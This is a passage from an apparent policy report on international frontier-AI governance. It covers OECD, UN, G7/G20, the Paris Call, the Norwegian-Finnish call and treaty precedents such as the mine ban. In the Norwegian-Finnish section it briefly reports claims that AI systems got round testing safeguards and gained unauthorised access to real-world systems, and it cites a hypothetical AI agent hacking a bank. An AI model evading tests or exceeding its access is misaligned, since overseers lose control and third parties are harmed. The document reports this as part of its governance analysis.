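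In practice, no single number fully measures strictness either, although compute thresholds come close. A lower threshold covers more models. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the strictest would start regulating models at 10²¹ calculations, while the campaign group PauseAI's would start at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Governments could agree on a threshold and still disagree about what developers above it must do.

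### What an OECD convention could reach

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The OECD has 38 members, including the United States but not China. If every member ratified a convention, it would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as smaller developers such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Members could require those companies to submit their models for outside testing, report serious incidents and stop the release of any model that failed a test.

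Such a convention could also affect some AI activity in other countries. Members could bar companies in their markets from selling or hosting a Chinese model that independent evaluators had not tested. They also control part of the supply of AI hardware, since American companies design many of the leading chips and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Taiwan is not an OECD member, so the convention's members would need its government's cooperation on the chips made there.

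But OECD members could not compel a Chinese company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba to test a model before training or using it in China. The Chinese government would have no duty to tell members about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. If a Chinese company published a model's weights, members could forbid their own companies to use it, but they could hardly stop individuals from downloading it.

China's absence also gives the United States a reason to refuse to join. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), reported that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails. An American president could object that an OECD treaty would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on. If the United States stayed out, the convention would still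 cover Mistral and Cohere, but few of the companies with the most capable models. The United States and China could avoid this objection by writing the first text together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

A small organisation can still include reluctant governments. Countries joined the OECD for its work on economic policy and were not chosen for their views on AI. If a convention needed every member's agreement, the most reluctant member would set the terms, as E does in the example. Under the OECD's founding convention, a member can abstain from a decision without blocking the others, so a willing majority could go ahead if the rest abstained. The OECD's 38 members could therefore produce a weaker text than three determined governments would, and being smaller than the United Nations is an advantage only if the reluctant members abstain.

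### Proposals on venue and joining

Some researchers would combine a broad treaty with a narrow one. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a framework convention to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. Protocols would follow on subjects such as access to AI, benefit sharing and military use. The paper calls for a protocol on public safety and security to be among the first, and suggests that a core group could adopt it initially, although it should eventually apply everywhere.

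The safety protocol would sort AI into four levels of risk. Governments would not coordinate regulation of low-risk AI. Higher-risk systems would need licences under common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop extremely risky ones until adequate safeguards existed. A council would take the political decisions, and an agency would set standards and check that states followed them.

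This arrangement deals with part of the legitimacy problem. Poorer countries could join the parent convention for its promises on access and benefits, and would have a seat there while a smaller group worked on safety. The top two levels, the ban and the joint laboratory, are harder to start with a core group. A ban on extremely risky AI protects people only if it binds every state able to build such AI, and a joint laboratory has no monopoly while a non-party runs a competing one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues explain that universal application is meant to ensure that no country imposes unacceptable risks on everyone else. A core group could run the licensing system immediately, but the ban and the laboratory would need at least the United States and China.

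The CIGI proposal is flexible on venue and would use existing bodies where possible. But it concluded in 2024 that the work of the UN and the AI safety summits (meetings of governments and companies that began in Britain in 2023) was not on track to deal with the hardest cases, such as detecting or preventing the development of unacceptably dangerous systems.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend in their review, developers would face audits of their models, information security and management above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar ones. A treaty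 that began with this network would have trained evaluators from the first day, and its first members would probably be a small group without China.

The power to pause is the strictest part of the plan and the hardest to justify with current tests. The review itself describes evaluation as an immature science and notes that, according to Britain's institute, tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government whose leading company had to stop work because of a disputed test would want to help choose the testers. This favours starting with a few governments that trust one another's institutes. Parties that joined later would then have to accept the judgement of evaluators they had not helped to appoint, unless each could contribute some of its own.

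Huw Roberts and colleagues are more sceptical of new institutions. In *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward* (2024), they argue that states struggle to cooperate on AI because they compete with one another over it and because the international institutions that might help work badly. They conclude that governments should strengthen the existing "regime complex", the loose collection of overlapping bodies that already deal with AI, because this is more realistic and desirable than creating a powerful central institution.

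Their case is persuasive on feasibility, because governments that cannot agree on a new agency can still give more staff and clearer tasks to organisations they already belong to. But these bodies have mostly produced broad principles and voluntary commitments, and Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers consider such measures insufficient for advanced AI. More staff would help the bodies coordinate and advise, but would not oblige any company to delay a release. Strengthening them could still be a useful step towards a treaty. If a founding group later agreed on binding duties, it could ask the existing bodies to receive incident reports or write technical standards, instead of waiting for a new agency to hire staff.

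### The groups forming in 2026

Governments have begun to form smaller groups on AI, though none has produced a treaty. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. A week earlier, President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Experts feared that attackers could use one of the company's models, Mythos, to find flaws in computer code as easily as defenders could. The scheme could let approved countries or companies get round the restrictions and strengthen their cybersecurity against rivals such as China.

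Évian shows why governments find it easier to share sensitive capabilities with a few allies, and why outsiders may distrust the result. Access under such a scheme would be a favour that Washington could withdraw, whereas a treaty could make it a right for states that accept duties in return. Offering defensive tools on those terms would give other states a strong reason to join, but it would not tempt China, because the scheme is partly meant to defend against China.

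The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, which many participants joined by video. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color described the meeting as a continuation of the contacts between leaders and AI companies at Évian, and reported that the UN and the OECD sent representatives. According to the dpa-AFX news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the official list of participants included the leaders of eight countries besides France, but no representative of the European Union. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign the call.

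The published lists of signatories to the Paris declaration conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

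Japan did not sign the final document, as ASCII.jp reported in *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, explained that nobody should prejudge any particular approach at this stage. The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so someone probably confused the participants with the signatories. Britain or Sierra Leone may have signed afterwards, since the Canadian government noted that the list was still open and changing, but six is the safest count.

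The wording also differs. The copies published by the Dutch government and the French presidency (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. A treaty's depositary would prevent such confusion. The discrepancy is only a nuisance in a political declaration, but it would be a serious problem if companies had to know which governments could inspect them.

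The signatories made three main commitments. Policymakers, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. An existing network of government testing bodies would help make results comparable between countries.

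The second commitment covers responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut down the systems they control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Policymakers recognised a need for laws that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

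Under the third commitment, signatories would share information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early warning signs. They would also consider whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, and governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Several of these promises resemble provisions a convention would need, but the signatories did not agree on any level of risk at which a developer must stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted the absence of shared risk limits and reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth. BetaKit, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

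Other states and companies can join by endorsing the declaration, without an invitation from the existing signatories, a vote in parliament or a test of whether they can keep the promises. But an endorsement creates no legal duty. The founders have made the commitments weak and let anyone join, which gives up the main advantage of starting small. That may be sensible if they see the declaration as preparation for something stricter.

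The Paris Call partly makes up for its missing governments by including companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the United States did not, so the call reaches some of the most important American developers directly. A treaty could not easily do the same, because it relies on states to regulate companies. But Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the Chinese government or any Chinese developer, and the companies that signed can drop their voluntary promises if competitors gain an advantage.

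The Paris group is not the only candidate. Finland and Norway signed in Paris after leading the September call for control of frontier models, which France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promised to host an AI summit soon and to encourage wider use of the Hiroshima process, a set of voluntary AI rules that the G7 launched under Japan's presidency in 2023. These groups are not yet rivals, since their members overlap and their aims are similar, but they compete for ministers' attention, and a government that dislikes one approach can say it prefers another.

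On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims, including keeping AI under human control, reporting incidents quickly and having independent experts check developers. The G20 includes the governments that an OECD convention or the Paris Call would miss, but it works by consensus, and a compact that satisfied Washington and Beijing might contain little. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an enikos.gr report on an analysis by Politico, quotes an unnamed senior figure familiar with the government's discussions who favours something close to a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition might give Britain stricter promises from fewer countries, but Britain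 would then have to persuade the United States and China to accept them.

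## The United Nations' own record on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the UN's members have created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on how to govern it. They have not agreed to write a treaty, and the UN official who organised the latest summit said its proposed framework would not be a treaty. The only UN-backed talks aimed at binding limits on a use of AI concern autonomous weapons, and they have run since 2014 without reaching formal negotiations.

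### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting, in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality, so the United States and China can have at most four seats between them. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publishes a yearly summary to inform policy, but does not recommend policies. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI.

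The Assembly had confirmed the panel's members by February 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that they joined Secretary-General António Guterres to launch a preliminary report on 1 July. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), by UNRIC, the UN's information office for western Europe, quotes the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

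The panel cannot enter a laboratory or require a company to hand over test results, so its members have to rely on published research and whatever developers choose to share. Developers are usually the first to see that a model is dangerous. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the panel's warning that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report test results to a body that the panel could consult.

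The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. In his opening speech, which the United Nations published, Guterres said the panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction". The Dialogue has little power to do that, because nobody has to accept its co-chairs' summary. Opening treaty negotiations would need a separate decision by the Assembly or a group of states.

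The Dialogue has been more successful at widening participation. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a debate on AI before. He presumably meant meetings devoted to AI governance, since the figure is close to the 118 countries that Camelli and de Mooij counted outside existing initiatives. The figure is good evidence that the UN can bring in governments that smaller groups leave out, but not that those governments influenced anything.

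Many of these governments have also been wary of AI safety. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted language on safety because they suspected that richer countries would use it to deny them AI. She now sees more agreement on managing risks. If she is right about the original suspicion, a UN treaty that dealt only with the dangers of frontier models would struggle to win a majority, and its supporters would probably have to offer access to AI as well.

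UN officials do not expect a treaty soon. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Both were speaking at a UN event, where officials have good reason to sound hopeful.

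### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, during the week when national leaders address the General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call for control of frontier models. The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published is less than a page long. Its signatories note that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then make three requests:

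1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
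3. UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". It would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The request for an institution is the most ambitious, but the word "explore" commits nobody to creating one. The signatories addressed it to all UN members and did not offer to found the institution themselves. They left open whether it would be a UN agency, a body set up by a separate treaty or a new office in an existing organisation. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the call was not binding and did not specify which capabilities would trigger action. Guterres welcomed the proposal.

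The institution's three tasks would require very different powers. UN agencies already set standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. Such recommendations are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn this one into a testing system. An institution that built on existing mechanisms might therefore start with tests that Chinese experts had done much to shape, which would make it harder to persuade the United States to accept them.

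Verification would require much more authority. Outsiders cannot check how a company trained or tested a model unless the company lets them in or its government compels it to, and a government that wanted to keep inspectors out could refuse to join. "Enable verification" may also mean something weaker than inspection, such as the institution publishing methods and training evaluators while governments check one another.

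The UN would need almost no new power to convene states, because Article 35 of its Charter already allows any member to bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council. But governments lack a reliable signal that it is time to meet. To create one, they would have to agree on capability thresholds, decide who measures models against them, and require developers to report when a model crosses one. Otherwise the UN might first learn of a dangerous capability from a company's announcement, when the model was already in use.

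Twenty-two leaders signed at launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and the other 21 came from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed (Office of the President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen of them belong to the OECD, and none is in Latin America.

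Other governments have joined since. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* paraphrased Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that the total had reached 32 states and the Commission by late November. Leaders from 31 countries attended an online meeting that Støre and Stubb held on 28 October. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, took part and offered his country's expertise to working groups on particular subjects, as Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reported.

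The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and Russia did not sign at launch. The signatories included Canada, home of the developer Cohere, and the United Arab Emirates, which has its own Falcon models, but none of the governments that regulate the leading developers.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the call because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, and companies can carry on as before in the meantime. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that the European Union and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His argument is good for incidents that have already happened, since prosecutors do not need a treaty to charge a company whose system broke into someone's network. But punishing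 companies afterwards is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, and his plan depends on the United States, which might not enforce its laws strictly against its own leading companies. Governments could also enforce existing laws while they negotiated a treaty.

### Washington and Beijing at the Security Council

Two days after the launch, the Security Council discussed AI. The Council is the only UN organ that can impose duties on countries without their consent, because Article 25 of the Charter requires members to carry out its decisions. Each of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a decision, so none of them has to accept duties it opposes.

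According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked governments to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, agree on common tests, improve verification and create an international system for reporting serious incidents. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Both were asking for international rules that the United States government did not want.

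Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He wanted each government to develop its own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation limited to sharing best practices. His language was stronger at an AI summit in Delhi in February, when he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Even so, the United States and 85 other countries signed the summit's main statement, Free Malaysia Today reported. The statement contained only voluntary measures. The United States therefore seems to object to international authority over AI companies, and it may accept a text that lets each country decide its own rules.

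China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. This sounds much closer to the Norwegian-Finnish proposal, but China had not signed that proposal two days earlier. China risks little by supporting stronger rules in general terms while American opposition keeps anyone from drafting them. A better test would be whether China agreed to let foreign evaluators examine models in Chinese laboratories. Until someone proposes that in a draft treaty, nobody can tell how firm China's support is.

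Britain and France were more favourable. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. But the United States could have vetoed any attempt by the Council to impose one. The General Assembly could call a treaty conference without American consent, but Washington could ignore the result.

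The two leading powers also talk to each other directly. President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House the next day, with AI on the agenda, and Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. If the two governments settle the hardest questions between themselves, the UN might later be asked to extend their agreement to other states.

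### Bridgetown

Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026, made his last major attempt at a common approach on 23 November at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which he hosted with Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley. According to Arab News, he asked member states "to develop within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

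He was less demanding when he spoke to reporters at the close. He told them the summit had called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments could meet that request by holding one meeting in 2027, whereas completing a framework within a year would be unusually fast for the UN.

The organisers had never planned a treaty. Before the summit Gill said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, but a structure to help countries build their own safety systems, as HeadTopics reported. He explained the idea at greater length to Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Countries would make different choices but share some common features:

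- a shared understanding of new risks, and common terms for describing them
- evaluations whose results they could compare
- information about serious incidents and near misses
- stronger national capacity to test models
- safeguards that work across borders and that independent experts can verify.

Most of these features also appear in proposals for a convention, so the framework could make one easier to negotiate if it led governments to use the same terms and trust one another's test results. The independent oversight that Guterres wanted would be difficult without a treaty or national law, because overseers could examine only the companies and governments that invited them, and the most careless would have the least reason to do so. A voluntary framework would therefore mainly help governments that already wanted to manage the risks.

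It could still help many of them. Gill cited a World Bank report that found 500 incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and similar emergencies, in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. He also pointed out that AI can cause harm wherever people use it without adequate safeguards, not only when a leading laboratory makes a mistake. A poor country may more urgently need engineers who can repair a hospital's computers than a seat at talks on compute thresholds. The UN already supports 27 AI training and research centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres has also proposed a fund for this purpose, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reported that the summit's declaration named no donors.

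Mottley proposed that small countries make the right to switch off an AI system a condition of buying it, which they could do without waiting for a treaty. She also said that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Barbados alone has little bargaining power over a large AI company, but a group of buyers with the same contract terms would have more. President Emmanuel Macron argued similarly by video that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed the call.

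The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed itself to the framework. The next opportunities are the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, a summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. A new Secretary-General will be in office by then and will have to decide whether to keep pressing for the framework.

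### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The talks on autonomous weapons are the longest-running example of how UN-backed negotiations on AI fare when any state can block a decision. These weapons can select and attack targets without human control. Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, warned in 2013 that they might unlawfully kill civilians. Governments began discussing the weapons in Geneva the following year, Dwan told Goldberg.

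States chose to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. The choice had a clear advantage, because Russia, the United States and China were all parties and had less to fear from a forum where they could block rules they opposed. In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. They later gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain.

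When the deadline arrived in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The parties did not commit to binding rules, although Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of the year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that others might see it less favourably.

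Campaigners blamed Russia above all, and also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. Their account is hard to confirm because a consensus rule leaves no record of votes, and a government can object in private or stay silent while another objects. There is better evidence on Russia. When the General Assembly voted in December 2024 on a resolution calling for further talks on these weapons, 166 states were in favour, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea were against.

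That vote also shows that the UN does not always require consensus. The Assembly decides by vote, so it could record that a large majority of members wanted to go further than the Geneva talks allowed. The consensus rule in Geneva belongs to one weapons treaty, and a conference on an AI convention could choose a different rule, as Article 9 of the Vienna Convention allows.

A vote might not have produced a better treaty on autonomous weapons. The main military powers came to Geneva partly because of the consensus rule, and a majority could outvote Russia but could not make it join the resulting treaty. Twelve years of talks have at least kept those powers discussing the law, but campaigners say that armies have meanwhile begun to use drones that can attack without a human decision. Waiting for consensus does more harm when a technology changes this quickly, because an agreement in 2028 may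 have to deal with weapons that did not exist when the parties set the deadline.

### Two ways round a veto

Treaty supporters have got round a veto before, once by leaving the forum and once by taking a blocked text to the General Assembly.

The first case began under the same convention on conventional weapons. In 1996 its parties agreed only to tighten limits on the use of anti-personnel mines, which were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Countries that supported a ban prepared a draft among themselves, and almost 90 states negotiated the final text in Oslo in under three weeks, under rules that allowed them to adopt it by a two-thirds majority.

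The United States took part in the Oslo conference and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. If the conference had needed consensus, it would have had to accept the exceptions or give up the treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999, after 40 had ratified it. The UN Secretary-General is its depositary, and it now has about 160 parties. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

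The treaty has saved lives without them, because a government that clears its own minefields protects its own people whatever the United States does. But its members are still exposed to neighbours outside the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would withdraw, citing the threat from Russia. Finland, which a year later helped to lead the call for control of AI, had decided that it could not give up a weapon that Russia kept. A government in an AI treaty might also withdraw if a rival outside it were gaining a military advantage.

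The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons, from tanks to rifles, and forbids a sale if the seller knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. The General Assembly started the process that led to the treaty in 2006. In 2009 the United States agreed to support negotiations on condition that decisions were made by consensus. The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a text after the United States asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft.

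The draft's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India were among the 23 states that abstained. The treaty entered into force in December 2014 and now has more than 110 parties. The United States voted for it and signed it but never ratified it, and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to. China acceded in 2020, but Russia and India have not joined.

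| Process | How states could adopt a text | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | Consensus | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part |
| 1997 mine ban treaty | Two-thirds vote at a conference outside the UN | Never signed | Never signed | Never signed |
| 2013 Arms Trade Treaty | Majority vote in the General Assembly, after consensus failed | Signed, then renounced | Never signed | Joined in 2020 |

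The route a treaty takes affects its text. At Oslo, supporters of a ban kept it strict because they were willing to proceed without the United States. The Arms Trade Treaty's drafters had spent two conferences trying to satisfy every government, so the Assembly voted on a text that already contained their compromises. The vote overrode the objections of three states, but it could not restore stricter terms that negotiators had given up to keep the larger powers in the talks.

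The Assembly route would suit an AI convention if most governments, including the United States and China, could accept a draft and a few others were holding it up. That is not the case in 2026, because the United States opposes even the idea of a global regulator. The Oslo route would let the states behind the Norwegian-Finnish call write strict rules now and deposit the treaty with the Secretary-General, if he agreed to take it. But those states would need a way to influence American and Chinese companies from outside, such as conditions on access to their own markets, or a reason for the United States and China to join later.

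## The OECD's AI principles and how they spread beyond its members

Supporters of a smaller host can point to the spread of the OECD's AI principles beyond its members. The OECD's members adopted the principles in May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed a version of them. A few more countries have since endorsed the original, and the European Union has put the OECD's definition of an AI system into law. This is good evidence that other governments will borrow a text written at the OECD, but the principles demand very little, so it is weak evidence that those governments would accept binding duties there.

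### What the OECD can adopt

The OECD, founded in 1961 and based in Paris, is an organisation in which governments compare economic and social policies and agree on common standards. Its 38 members include the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, most of the European Union and a few middle-income countries such as Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye. Non-members include China, India, Russia, Indonesia and every African state. A country can join only if the existing members unanimously invite it.

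The OECD's members govern it through a Council, which can adopt decisions and recommendations. A decision binds every member that does not abstain. A recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD regards it as a political commitment and expects governments that endorse it to do their best to carry it out. Governments can also negotiate a treaty within the organisation. An OECD convention on AI would be a treaty, so joining it would be a much heavier commitment than endorsing the AI principles, which are a recommendation.

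The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) took about a year to write. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee decided to form a group of experts, which grew to more than 50 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned its conclusions into a draft and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. A treaty would probably take longer, because governments argue harder over words that will bind them and must then ratify the result.

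The recommendation sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI: inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, which are to invest in research, provide data and infrastructure, adapt their regulations, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it adopted a new definition of an AI system to take account of generative AI, only 23 days after the committee had approved the draft. A broader revision in May 2024 dealt with misuse and disinformation and called for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Revising this quickly is an advantage for rules on a fast-changing technology, but it is possible partly because states do not have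 to ratify a recommendation. A treaty could be updated almost as quickly only if its parties agreed in advance to let a committee change the technical parts.

The Council also told the committee to report on how governments carry out the principles. The next report is due by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. The recommendation does not require governments to submit their own reports.

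### What each group of countries accepted

The most direct way for a non-member to take up the principles is to become an adherent, a state that has endorsed the recommendation, as the Council invites all non-members to do. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) listed six that signed up on the first day: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) named eight non-member adherents as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Together with the 38 members and the European Union, they make up the 47 adherents the OECD (2024) counted when it announced the May revision. Others may have joined since.

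The total of 46 countries makes the spread look larger than it was. Forty-two endorsed the principles on the first day, and only Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine joined them over the next nearly five years. Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania had already asked to join the OECD by 2019, so they had a reason to endorse its standards that had nothing to do with AI and that a government with no wish to become a member would not share.

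An adherent makes a political commitment to promote the principles and follow the recommendations in its national policies, which requires no parliamentary vote or new law. Non-member adherents had no vote in the Council when it revised the text. That matters little for a recommendation, but most parties to a treaty would not accept it.

The OECD's principles spread through the G20 to large countries that had not endorsed the OECD's own text. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers issued the G20 AI Principles, drawn from the OECD recommendation, and the leaders welcomed them at their summit in Osaka. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa all belong to the G20, but none of them was an adherent to the OECD recommendation in early 2024.

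These six governments accepted less than the adherents did. The G20 supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments, and it did not ask anyone to report on what its members did next. The OECD's later changes do not alter the G20 text, so China and India never welcomed the 2024 passage on overriding or shutting down a dangerous system, which is the part closest to frontier AI safety.

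It probably also mattered that the invitation came from the G20, of which China and India are members. They accepted the OECD's wording without accepting any role for the OECD, whereas joining a convention hosted by the OECD would mean accepting both.

The text also spread in a third way, through its definition of an AI system. It defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. According to the OECD, both the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the updated definition. The definition helps to determine which products these laws cover, but the organisations that wrote the laws set the duties. Through the AI Act, the OECD's wording has legal effect even in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which were neither OECD members nor adherents in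 2024.

| How the text spread | Who took it up | What they accepted | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Eight non-members and the European Union, by 2024 | A political commitment to the principles and recommendations | Possible criticism from other adherents |
| G20 principles | China, India and four other non-adherents, with the rest of the G20 | Support for the principles only | None |
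| Definition of an AI system | The European Union and the Council of Europe | One definition within their own binding rules | Whatever penalties those rules contain |

The OECD's definition of an AI system would be less useful in a treaty on frontier models, because it covers spam filters as well as the most capable systems. The drafters would still have to agree on a measure of compute or capability to identify the models that need testing.

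### Whether adherents changed their policies

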